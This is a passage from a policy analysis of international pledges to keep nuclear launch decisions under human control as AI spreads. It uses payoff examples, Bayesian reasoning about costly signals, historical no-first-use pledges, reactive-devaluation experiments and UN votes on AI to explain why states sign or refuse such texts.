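| Net value of signing | −7 | +2 |

B can honestly call the text fair because it places the same limits on both states, but A can refuse it without wanting war. A would break even only if the chance of needing the option fell to 3%, or if B's restraint were worth 10 to A. B also can't win A's consent by sharing its own gain, because B gains only 2 and A loses 7.

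A weaker promise may suit both better. If they exempt the one emergency that A worries about most, A's expected loss drops to 2 and B's to 0.5, while the benefit of matching restraint drops to 2.5 for each. A now gains a net 0.5, and B still gains 2. A designer who insists on the stronger text just because it is stronger would lose this agreement.

Two things complicate the calculation. An option to use nuclear weapons first is supposed to deter attacks every day, so a state may value it far more than the small chance of using it suggests. But a state could also break the promise in an emergency. The more it expects to do so, the less it gives up by signing. Its rival can work this out too, and so gains less from the promise.

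Uncertainty adds a separate reason to wait. Suppose a third state, C, will lose either 0 or 4 by signing, with equal probability, and will learn which in a year. Matching restraint is again worth 3. If C signs now, it gains 1 on average. If it waits, it can sign only if the loss is 0, so it gains 1.5 on average. C would therefore put off an agreement that it expects to benefit from, as long as the offer stays open and C loses less than 0.5 by waiting a year. C would sign now if the offer expired before it learned its loss, and it might also sign now if the agreement were easy to leave.

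The withdrawal clause in China's draft is meant to provide such an exit. It is less useful in a crisis, when a government that withdraws from an NFU treaty has more or less announced that it is thinking about using nuclear weapons.

### Why states wait to restrict new weapons

The political scientist Justin Canfil has studied this delay across military technologies. Developing weapons is expensive and uncertain, and it would be cheaper to agree on a ban first, so he asks why states so often build weapons before banning them (Belfer Center seminar notice, *Controlling Tomorrow*).

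*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised May 2026) attributes states' failure to restrict new technologies in advance more to secrecy than to the usual explanation, that governments cannot foresee the harm. A state that is first to develop a technology hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it. Rivals hide theirs too, so the leader cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology has usually emerged or is already in service, and it is too late to restrict it in advance. In Canfil's formal model, leaders learn about their rivals as the competition proceeds and get caught in contests they cannot win.

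On this account, early restriction appeals only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that suspects its lead will be short. Such a state gives up an advantage it expects to lose soon anyway, and it avoids the race. A state that expects to stay ahead doesn't have this reason to sign.

Canfil tests the theory on two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on original data about anticipatory agreements since 1850. States did agree on limits in both fields. A 1971 treaty bans nuclear weapons on the seabed, and a 1977 treaty bans the hostile use of techniques that modify the environment on a large scale. The cases show that early control is possible, but they differ greatly from AI in one respect, since neither technology had a large civilian industry that would keep developing it regardless of military decisions.

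Canfil suggests his findings may offer insights into the race for superintelligence. They apply less directly to a human-control pledge, which restricts one use of AI but not its development. They still help with timing, because an offer is more likely to succeed while the leading state doubts its lead will last. Good intelligence about rivals may create that doubt.

### What a human-control pledge might cost

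States with missiles in fixed silos may have to launch on warning, before incoming weapons destroy the missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains that AI could help such a state resolve conflicting signals faster, or give it false signs of an attack. A state without silo missiles has much less need to decide quickly.

A pledge that covers warning systems should require the United States, Russia and, increasingly, China to give up the most. American officials believe China is moving towards launch on warning. A pledge that covers only the launch decision should require these states to give up little, because a leader would still decide, with whatever help the software provides. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in November 2026 that governments have found it relatively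 easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself.

This fits the Lima statement and the American vote against resolution 80/23, but it fits Britain's vote against the resolution poorly, since Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and has little reason to launch on warning. Either Britain objected to something else in the text, or it was voting with its allies.

A state with a small arsenal has a greater fear of a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy its nuclear weapons before it can fire them. AI could make that fear worse. The same article gives the example of software that combines data from advanced sensors to locate submarines, which are supposed to survive a first strike because nobody can find them. A human-control pledge would not remove this threat, because a human could still order an attack on the submarines the software finds.

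For a state with this worry, a rival's promise of human control might be worth close to 0, rather than the 3 in the table. The state might also give up more by making its own promise, if it hopes faster warning will help it avoid being disarmed. Chinese officials could well reason like this. Zhao reports that American debates about disarming an enemy, and the official emphasis on limiting damage from retaliation, have strengthened Beijing's belief that Washington prepares to fight nuclear wars. But it is an inference that Chinese officials apply this reasoning to AI pledges, and China did accept the Lima sentence, so it must have found a promise about the final decision acceptable, at least by November 2024.

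Rules fixed today also favour states that already have the capabilities they want. A moratorium on anti-satellite tests, for instance, restricts a state less if it has finished testing. With AI, however, the leading state may be the one that wants to delay the rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises a widespread doctrine that states should put off regulating AI until they have an unassailable lead. It argues that this makes sense only if a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

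A human-control pledge hardly meets the second condition, because it doesn't slow down any laboratory. An American official who believed the whole doctrine would still have little reason to refuse the Lima sentence. The same official might refuse a broader text for fear of the precedent it would set, but that fear has little to do with nuclear command.

States that are behind can have their own reason to delay because, like state C, they may not yet know which uses of AI they will want. Perry World House lists this wish for flexibility among the obstacles to agreement but thinks people often exaggerate such obstacles, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. It expects the capabilities covered by an agreement made now to stay in flux for years rather than months. That is encouraging for anyone who fears that an agreement will be obsolete at once, but it also means that governments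 will spend years finding out what they would have given up, and will still have reason to wait in the meantime.

### When a hidden cost explains too much

An analyst who is free to imagine what a government would lose by signing can explain any refusal. If the government signs, the analyst can say it had little to lose, and if it refuses, that it must have had something to lose that nobody could see. No vote could prove such an account wrong, and it would make every government that turned down a sensible offer look reasonable.

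The remedy is to tie the loss a state would suffer from making the promise to something outsiders could observe before it refused, such as an alliance, a type of missile or a published doctrine. It should then be possible to use that loss to predict who else will refuse, and the loss should change when the underlying fact changes. Russia's record on no first use (NFU) fits this standard well. Russia withdrew its NFU promise after its conventional forces grew weaker, but still gave the promise to a neighbour it was not trying to threaten with first use. Published reviews from three administrations and pressure from allies support the American case, though nobody has been able to observe what Washington would do without allies to protect.

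The evidence from the AI cases is weaker. Dependence on fast warning predicts the American vote on resolution 80/23 but not the British one. China's fear of a disarming strike gives it a plausible reason to be cautious about warning systems, but no Chinese vote or statement so far shows whether it is acting on that fear or on ordinary distrust.

Before making an offer, a designer can write down what they suspect the other side would lose by signing, then draft a text that avoids that loss. If the worry is about warning software, the text can exempt it and cover only the decision to launch. A government that had this worry should then be more willing to sign. If it refuses again and raises a new objection, the suspected loss was probably not the reason for the first refusal, or at least not the only one.

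## Judge what a promise without cost can prove

A promise that requires very little of a state may still not be worth making, because the rival may have no reason to believe it. A designer therefore needs to know what the rival would learn from a signature or a refusal.

### What a signature does to a belief

In a made-up example, American officials see a 30% chance that a rival is restrained, meaning that it will keep people in charge of nuclear decisions even in a war it is losing. The rival then signs a human-control pledge that both restrained and unrestrained states would sign. Out of 100 such rivals, all 30 restrained states and all 70 unrestrained ones would sign, so the officials would have no reason to change their 30% estimate.

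A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile plans would find more expensive than a state without them. Suppose that 80% of restrained states would send such a signal, but only 20% of unrestrained ones. Among the same 100 rivals, 24 restrained and 14 unrestrained states send it, so 24 of the 38 senders are restrained:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The result depends on the ratio of 80 to 20, so a signal that 40% of restrained and 10% of unrestrained states send would raise the belief just as far. A signal that 80% of both send would leave it at 30%, however much a state gave up to send it. A second, independent signal of the same strength as the first would raise the belief to 87%. If the rival sends no signal at all, the belief falls to about 10%, because most restrained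 states would have sent one.

The same rule applies to refusals. If restrained states turn down an empty pledge as often as unrestrained ones do, a refusal also leaves the belief at 30%. An official who treats a refusal as strong evidence that a state is unrestrained must be assuming something like a 10% refusal rate among restrained states and 50% among the others, which would lower the belief to 8%. Resolution 80/23 is evidence against that assumption, because unless the United States, Britain and France were lying when they restated their commitment to human control, restrained states refuse such texts quite often.

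### Tying hands and sinking costs

The standard account, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, usually because voters or other domestic audiences would punish them (an "audience cost"). They sink costs when they incur the cost at once, whatever they do afterwards, for example by mobilising troops. Slantchev argues that military moves such as mobilisation do both, and that theories which treat them only as sunk costs underrate them.

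Much of this theory is about threats, and reassurance is harder. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find sunk costs poorly suited to this. An aggressive state can later exploit the trust it gains, so it benefits more from being trusted than a restrained state does and will accept sunk costs at least as large to look restrained.

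Suppose being trusted is worth 5 to a restrained state and 8 to an aggressive one. An upfront cost of 4 deters neither, and a cost of 6 deters only the restrained state. Any upfront cost high enough to deter the aggressive state also deters the restrained one. A penalty of 10 for breaking the promise deters only the aggressive state, which would lose 2 by signing and cheating. The restrained state would keep its word and never incur the penalty.

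But the penalty applies only if somebody notices the cheating. If rivals catch one breach in ten, the expected penalty is 1 and the cheat still gains 7. They would have to catch more than 80% of breaches before cheating stopped being worthwhile. Since a human-control pledge is so hard to verify, the real detection rate is probably far lower. Tying hands is therefore a weak way to make this promise credible, even if a president makes it on television.

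Another doubt Patell and Guest raise about audience costs is that American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States came out ahead. But they also cite a 2025 survey experiment that concluded audience costs can make assurances credible, so the question is open.

Their paper also describes two problems that arise over time. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that has since become much more powerful, though this problem arises mainly in their extreme scenario, in which one country gains overwhelming power through AI. A government that is sincere today may also change its mind or lose office, and this problem already applies to human-control pledges. The United States kept its own promise throughout, but a rival that saw it endorse the Seoul text and then vote against resolution 80/23 would have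 learned not to rely too much on American endorsements.

### Whether rivals believed the no-first-use pledges

No-first-use (NFU) pledges provide the best historical test, because several states made them and their adversaries had decades to react. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024) studied when adversaries find such pledges credible. Their theory starts from costly signals. A state estimates the danger of nuclear first use from its political relationship with the opponent and what the opponent's forces can do, both of which it can observe without a pledge.

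They conclude that adversaries believe a pledge only under one of two conditions:

- The political relationship is already relatively benign.
- The state that made the pledge has no military ability to use nuclear weapons first against that adversary.

The second condition is strict because, when relations are hostile, even a latent ability to strike first is enough to make an adversary distrust the pledge and keep planning for a first strike. Talmadge and colleagues tested the theory on Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges and rarely found either condition met. An earlier draft, which Talmadge presented at an online University of Oslo event, examined China from 1964, India from 1999 and the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1991. It concluded more bluntly that in the rare cases where adversaries believe a pledge, the pledge is almost by definition unnecessary.

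American reactions to China's pledge fit the theory. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress, "I could drive a truck through that no first use policy." A congressional commission said in 2023 that the policy probably allowed a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened China's nuclear forces or command system. Mount, who quotes both, lists other cases that American experts doubt the pledge covers, such as the loss of territory that China claims.

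Americans doubted the pledge even though China had backed it by limiting its own forces. For decades China stored its warheads at central sites, away from the missiles. Before a strike, crews would have had to distribute the warheads and attach them. This would have taken time and made the arsenal easier to destroy, so Mount counts the practice as a costly signal. Many mobile missile units still work this way, but the United States believes that part of the force is now at higher readiness. The practice was a costly signal only while China maintained it, and any change to it now worries Washington more than the unchanged pledge reassures it.

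India's pledge has significant qualifications. India and Pakistan are also hostile, and Indian forces could strike first, so neither condition holds and the theory predicts that Pakistan will plan as if the pledge did not exist. Russia and China were on friendly terms when they exchanged their promise in 1994. If they believed each other, they already had little reason to fear a nuclear attack.

This evidence is limited because the test covers only three states' pledges, and officials sometimes have a motive to sound unconvinced. An American official who admitted to believing China's pledge would invite the question of why Washington does not match it. A pledge can also influence audiences other than the adversary. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that earlier analyses exaggerated the drawbacks of an American NFU doctrine and underestimated its benefits, because they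 focused on deterrence and neglected aims such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. An American pledge that China ignores might still help with those aims.

The second condition is almost impossible to meet for AI. A state with modern computing can always write software that acts on a warning, so it will keep a latent ability to automate whatever it signs. But a state gains less by lying about human control than by lying about first use. A rival that believed a no-first-use pledge might relax its alert or leave forces exposed. It's hard to see what a rival would relax because it believed that a person makes the final decision.

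### Soviet war plans behind the 1982 pledge

After German reunification in 1990, the Defence Ministry in Bonn obtained about 25,000 East German army documents, which let outsiders see some of the planning behind the Soviet pledge of 1982. *Warsaw Pact Military Planning in Central Europe* (German Defence Ministry, 1992) reported that the Soviet-led alliance's plans were offensive and did not change until the second half of the 1980s. The pledge produced no visible change in them.

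In a 1980 exercise, the first wave of Soviet and East German forces would have had some 840 tactical nuclear weapons (585 missiles and 255 bombs). In numerous exercises, commanders treated nuclear use as either a surprise first strike or a response. In 1983, a year after the pledge, the Soyuz-83 exercise had troops reaching the French border by the 13th or 15th day. Marshal Kulikov, the alliance's commander, said there that they had to consider "the entire arsenal of weapons of mass destruction" in a future war.

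These documents are strong evidence about preparations but weaker evidence of a broken promise. The detailed nuclear plan dates from 1980, before the pledge. After 1981, the next operational plans for nuclear use that the ministry found are from 1988. The pledge could have had some effect on exercises, but the gap could equally be due to missing documents, since staffs had standing orders to destroy the Soyuz documents after each exercise and only the 1983 set survived. The scenarios also usually assumed that NATO had attacked first, although the ministry considers that assumption a formality. The files contain nothing on how Soviet leaders would have decided to use nuclear weapons, or on real Soviet plans outside the exercises.

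The Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives* dates the end of the alliance's pre-emptive nuclear strategy to 1986, a year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. If that is right, the plans stayed in place for four years after the promise, until a new leader changed them. This supports Talmadge and colleagues, who expect politics and military forces to matter more than declarations.

Western analysts did not read Soviet actions reliably either. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, Soviet exercises in the 1970s consistently indicated that Moscow intended to "go first and go big" with nuclear strikes, yet some American analysts persuaded themselves that it would not do so in a real war. Soviet planners expected rapid escalation because they thought NATO's exercises regularly ended that way.

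### Why refuse an empty promise?

If a pledge would not change the rival's belief, signing it brings no reassurance, and even a small disadvantage may lead a government to refuse. But refusing looks bad, so each supposed disadvantage of signing must outweigh that embarrassment, and it should fit what states have done.

Accepting a rival's proposal may give the proposer the credit. A State Department official treated China's NFU proposal of 2024 as an attempt to deflect responsibility, and Mount expects that even talks on the subject would let Beijing promote its policy and press Washington to explain its own. But a refusal often gives the proposer more credit, since the proposer can tell everyone that its rival turned down a promise of peace. Signing jointly, as Biden and Xi did in Lima, lets both leaders claim the success. Credit is a good reason to refuse only if signing would also endorse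 the proposer's account of who is to blame. It explains little about resolution 80/23, since Mexico is not a nuclear rival of any state.

Signing a commitment also gives a government's critics a text to quote against it. Nobody has defined "human control", so a rival could allege a breach whenever news of a new warning system leaked, and the accused government could not clear itself without revealing how the system works. Russia's complaint that the resolution was open to "varied interpretations" comes close to this objection. According to Mount, American experts have a related worry that having to withdraw an NFU promise in a crisis could cause escalation or damage American credibility.

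The fear of being accused of breaking a promise holds up better as a reason, but it needs one correction. Washington, London and Paris have promised human control in their own words, so critics can already accuse them of breaking that promise. Signing a new text exposes them to more accusations only where it goes further than their existing promises. If this fear drives them, they should accept narrow texts and refuse broad ones, which matches Lima and resolution 80/23. The match is imperfect because the three governments gave a different reason for their votes.

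Leaders may also face unequal punishment for breaking the same promise. Slantchev describes the common argument that democratic leaders can signal more credibly because their politics are open, so an opposition or a newspaper can punish them for breaking their word. This argument implies that the same promise binds an American president more tightly than a Chinese one. An American official could reasonably conclude that the bargain is unequal and that China's promise proves less than America's.

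If this were a major cause of refusals, authoritarian governments should sign empty texts more freely than democracies do. But in Seoul the three Western allies signed, while China and Russia did not. Doubts about whether voters punish broken promises to adversaries weaken the argument further. It does not predict who signs, though some officials may believe it and it might explain individual decisions.

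### Distrust changes how people read a signal

An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine a signal with a prior belief, but must first estimate how likely a hostile state is to fake the signal. People who already distrust the sender tend to think that faking is easy.

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested how costly signals change beliefs, using two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs after a costly signal, so the signals moved opinion further apart. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a sender must know something about the recipient's outlook, because cost alone does not determine how a signal is interpreted.

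Two imaginary legislators show how this can happen. The first starts with a 50% belief that the rival is restrained and accepts the 80% and 20% rates from the earlier example, so the signal raises that belief to 80%. The second starts at 10% and suspects that 70% of unrestrained states, rather than 20%, would fake the signal, so the same signal raises the belief only to 11%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 69. If the second legislator had accepted the same rates as the first, the belief would have risen to 31%.

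*Quick on the Draw*, another survey experiment with a representative American sample, found a similar imbalance. People saw mobilising a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but they did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. A government that reduces its forces gradually may get almost no credit.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament as well as the public in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, and found that both tying hands and sinking costs shaped judgements of a state's resolve. But resolve means willingness to fight, and people may accept proof of that more easily than proof of peaceful intentions. None of these experiments tested Chinese or Russian officials, who would be the audience for most American offers.

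A signal that would convince a neutral observer may not convince the official who has to approve the agreement, so a designer should find out in advance what that official would accept as hard to fake.

### Signals a government could send about AI

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts possible AI signals into four groups. Fearon's two are tying hands, which covers policy statements, UN votes and public commitments to test models, and sunk costs, such as investments in testing facilities. The other two come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a monitoring system, fall due later whatever the state does. Reducible costs are paid now, but the state can recover them through its later conduct. In Quek's experiments, all four improved credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs did so even when they were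 low.

This makes reducible costs attractive for a human-control pledge. One example from CSET is AI models that are easier to interpret. A state that wants its officers to question the machine's advice recoups the expense, because they can see how the machine reached that advice. A state that plans to remove the officers gets much less for the same money. But the rival has to see the software, or at least good evidence of it.

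| Signal | Cost to a state that keeps people in control | Extra cost to a state that plans to automate | Why a rival may doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine on who decides | Reveals some procedures and limits later changes | Embarrassment if the truth emerges | The text may be false |
| Law requiring human authorisation | Legislative effort and less flexibility | Must repeal the law or break it in secret | Legislators may not see the real system |
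| Warheads stored apart from missiles | Slower response and a more vulnerable arsenal | Loses the instant launch that automation would allow | Crews can reunite them in a crisis |
| Outside testing of warning software | May expose data and weaknesses | Must prepare a false version for the testers | The tested version may not be the one in service |
| Software that officers can question | Development money, partly recovered in use | Money largely wasted | The software is secret |

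Storing warheads separately from missiles comes closest to a true costly signal, because it most hinders a state that plans to automate its launches. A program can't launch an armed missile in seconds if the warhead is in another building. But separate storage also demands by far the most from a state that fears a disarming strike, and few governments would accept it in exchange for a one-sentence commitment on AI.

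A change in forces can also mislead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives an example from March 1969, when Soviet leaders raised the alert of missile forces in the Far East for several days during border clashes with China. Governments raise alerts to prepare a launch, impress the opponent, or protect their forces from attack, and an observer who sees only the alert cannot tell which reason applies. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that AI adds to the problem because general-purpose models are easy to convert from civilian to military use, so a rival learns little about a state's intentions from the models that state builds.

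Doctrine is the easiest signal to send, but publishing it can backfire. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons, rivals might infer that it knew of some new AI capability and speed up their own work. They also mention the locks that prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons. These locks show that states will build restraints into their own weapons, but they prove little to an adversary because they restrain individuals rather than the government, which installed them and holds the codes.

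### What a cheap promise can still do

The case against empty promises assumes that the speaker would gain by deceiving the listener, which isn't always true. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a finding from the economists Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk that speakers can convey more precise information when their interests are closer to the listener's. China and the United States have opposed interests over Taiwan, but neither wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war.

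Suppose each state gets 4 if both keep people in control, 0 if only the other automates, and 3 if it automates itself, whatever the other does. Each will then keep people in control only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will. A promise can supply that confidence, and a state that means to automate has nothing to gain by lying, since it gets 3 either way. But if automating is worth 3.5 when the other keeps people in control, a liar gains half a point from being believed, and the promise loses much of its value. The usefulness of a human-control pledge therefore depends partly on a military judgement about whether a faster machine would give its owner an advantage over a rival that waits for a person.

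A promise may also restrict the government that makes it, even if it persuades nobody abroad. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitment and signalling as separate ways international institutions can affect states. Mount describes how a promise can restrict officials in Washington. They argue over the wording of a policy review or presidential speech, the finished text tends to close the debate for a time, and agencies then interpret it and carry it out. If the text ruled out automating a launch procedure, a general who wanted to automate it would have to reopen that debate.

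Mount doubts that the effect is strong without further orders. He writes that a presidential no-first-use statement would not by itself change war plans or forces, and that agencies would need more guidance and sustained effort to implement it. He adds that China would be more likely to disbelieve the statement if it saw that American officials were divided and their preparations had not changed.

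American promises have had mixed results. In 2010 the Obama administration promised in writing to work towards the conditions for a narrower nuclear policy. Most officials now think those conditions are further away, and the promise has had little visible effect. The 2022 promise of human control has done better, remaining in place after a change of president. But the military may never have wanted to automate the decision, in which case the promise has not yet changed what anyone does.

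## Choose who proposes it, where, and who must approve it

A state may accept or reject the same wording depending on who proposes it, where, and who has to approve it at home. A designer can choose the proposer and the forum. The approvers are mostly fixed, but they affect which proposer and which kind of text will work.

### Experiments that changed only the author

In January 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed to abolish nuclear weapons in three stages. The first was a 50% cut in strategic weapons over five to eight years, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross 1995) discusses a test of reactive devaluation in which Lee Ross and other American psychologists described such a plan to pedestrians in the San Francisco area and varied only the name of its author. Of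 the people told that the plan was President Reagan's, 90% said it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it was Gorbachev's.

The gap is large, but the respondents were passers-by in one part of one country. They heard a short description of a very ambitious plan and had no responsibility for the outcome. A foreign ministry would have the full text and several weeks to study it.

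Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested people living with the conflict in question. In the first of three studies, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by Israeli officials lower when they believed it was Palestinian. In the second, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when told it came from the other side. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one group's prejudices or on one side's plan.

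Reactions to a proposal's source depend on political outlook. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Israeli Arabs and Jewish hawks considered it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. So hawks may rate a proposal from their own government lower if they distrust the politicians behind it, which matters for any text that needs a legislature's approval.

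The third study examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who wrote it. If they do, two readers of the same text are in effect judging different agreements, and more precise definitions should bring their interpretations closer. A human-control pledge that doesn't define "human control" is easy to interpret in different ways.

A rival's reaction to a proposal can affect support for it, as can the fact that the rival proposed it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read a report about a concession offered by Israel. They viewed the concession more favorably when told that the Palestinians had rejected it than when told that they had accepted it. A government that loudly welcomes its rival's acceptance may therefore make the agreement harder for the rival to defend at home.

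These results support one another, but most come from one conflict and an overlapping group of researchers. Nobody appears to have repeated the Cold War survey with an AI pledge, or to have run such an experiment on Chinese, Russian or American officials.

### When it is reasonable to distrust the author

A lower rating does not prove bias, because a proposal's author is a clue to its contents. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes, points out that believing "what is good for them is bad for us" is not necessarily irrational. Someone unsure of a proposal's worth can sensibly consider who supports it.

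Some invented numbers show how much an official could reasonably discount a text because a rival proposed it. The official thinks that half of all possible texts on a subject would be good for the country. The rival would propose 20% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones, because it picks texts that suit itself. Once the official learns that the rival wrote a particular text, the chance that it is good falls from 50% to 25%, even if the official has no prejudice against the rival. But if the official has already studied the text and is 95% sure that it is good, learning that the rival wrote it should lower that only to about 86%.

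The discount should therefore shrink as the reader learns more about the terms. People in the San Francisco survey knew little else about the plan, so a good part of the 46-point gap could have been sensible caution. It is hard to hide an advantage in a one-sentence pledge, so if experts who have examined every word still reject it because of who wrote it, bias becomes a better explanation.

A rival's officials have some historical grounds for caution about the other side's proposals. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that American arms control proposals in the 1980s used the language of strategic stability but continued the competitive approach that historians have also found in the talks of the 1970s. The United States sought to limit Soviet advantages, such as greater numbers, while leaving its own strengths in high technology alone, so Soviet officials would often have been right to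 assume that an American draft favoured America.

Reagan's "zero" proposal of 1981 shows how hard it is to tell whether a state rejects an offer because of who made it or because of its terms. He asked the Soviet Union to dismantle medium-range missiles it had deployed since 1976. In return, the United States would cancel missiles that weren't due in Europe until late 1983 and that protests might have stopped anyway. Moscow immediately rejected the offer as propaganda. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated both sides' missiles of this kind. Reagan was the American leader both times, so his involvement alone can't explain the 1981 rejection. By 1987 the American missiles were in place, which gave Washington something to trade, and the Soviet Union had a new leader.

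### Did authorship lower the pledge's appeal to Beijing?

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, writing in Lawfare, suggested that reactive devaluation might have contributed to China's cautious response in November 2023. She also suggested that the offer may have been less attractive because Washington would have conceded nothing new. Beijing already had the American promise without giving anything in return, and accepting the offer would have required it to make a new promise of its own.

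Both suggestions are plausible, but neither has direct evidence behind it. Deeks says only that they "might have contributed". Testing them would require records of how Chinese officials discussed the offer, or an experiment that showed such officials the same text attributed to different proposers.

Events around the meeting count somewhat against a strong version of either explanation. Beforehand, an expert on the region told reporters that China had signalled interest in discussing rules for AI. Afterwards, Biden's aides said that his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's senior foreign policy official. So Beijing had not closed the subject. A year later it accepted the Lima sentence even though Washington still conceded nothing new on human control, so the lack of a concession was not an absolute obstacle. Authorship might still have been one,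 since the Lima text was a joint statement.

Hostility to the United States can't fully explain the resistance to the sentence on nuclear weapons in its February 2023 declaration, because governments that were not its rivals also hesitated. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the UN that many states had welcomed the sentence, but that consultations had shown the subject needed much more discussion. The United States therefore removed the sentence to keep it from becoming a "stumbling block".

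### The dispute over the UN as a forum

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of a 40-person scientific panel on the impacts and risks of AI. Newsday (2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate and had not been selected transparently. She said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead. In a speech to the Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had likewise rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

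António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued that the panel would let every state take part "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity. For a country without a leading AI laboratory, this is a strong argument, because like-minded nations may meet without inviting it. Guterres also said the panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. They include two Americans and two Chinese.

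The panel can't give anyone orders, so the American fear must be about what it could lead to. Yet *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 79. UNO GV* (2025), a voting record from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, lists the panel's founding resolution as adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, when Trump was already president. Either American opposition grew over the next six months, or the choice of members mattered more than Lovelace's broader language suggests. Membership certainly mattered to Ukraine, which abstained because one of the 40 experts was Russian.

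In November 2026, Western governments opposed a Russian draft resolution at the UN that affirmed the organization's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. The General Assembly's economic committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

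The Russian draft also covered support for the scientific panel, which most of the draft's Western opponents had voted for in February. According to Kommersant, the draft said that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life of an AI system. An American-led resolution of March 2024 contains almost the same words, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN General Assembly Adopts First AI-Related Resolution*. The United States still did not vote for Russia's draft.

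This looks like reactive devaluation, but the opponents gave other reasons. The European Union, for which Ireland spoke, objected that Russia's text was out of line with a previous commitment. It also accused Russia of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such arguments as tricks to delay important decisions. The co-sponsors Russia had recruited, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, were also unlikely to reassure European diplomats. We can't tell from the vote how a Swiss or Mexican draft with the same words would have done.

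Rivals sometimes accept each other's resolutions at the UN. Neither China nor Russia blocked the American resolution of March 2024, and that July the United States joined the consensus on a Chinese one about helping poorer countries develop AI. Both resolutions were about civilian AI and stressed its benefits.

Russia's support for the UN is selective. Its 2026 draft excluded military uses, and in November 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against a text on military AI, which the disarmament committee approved by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A designer who wants Russia to sign a nuclear pledge therefore shouldn't assume from its enthusiasm for the UN that it will accept one there. The United States, under its present administration, starts out opposed to any UN text on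 AI.

### What an American president can bind

A president commands the armed forces and so can promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control without anyone's approval, but the next president can reverse that promise just as easily. A treaty is harder to abandon, but it needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Agreements that a president concludes without a treaty vote fall between the two, though Congress may still have to pass laws to carry them out.

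A 1961 US law bars the executive from committing the country to limit its forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. A promise about who makes the final decision probably falls outside this law because it doesn't limit any weapon, but the law might cover a ban on a class of automated warning systems.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why hawks can sell arms control to the Senate more easily than doves. In their formal model, each politician chooses how much of the country's resources to spend on the military, and values a given level of spending as

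(1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

m is the share of resources that goes to the military, and r is the same share for the rival. The first term is what remains for consumption at home. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by g, the weight the politician puts on it, which is high for hawks.

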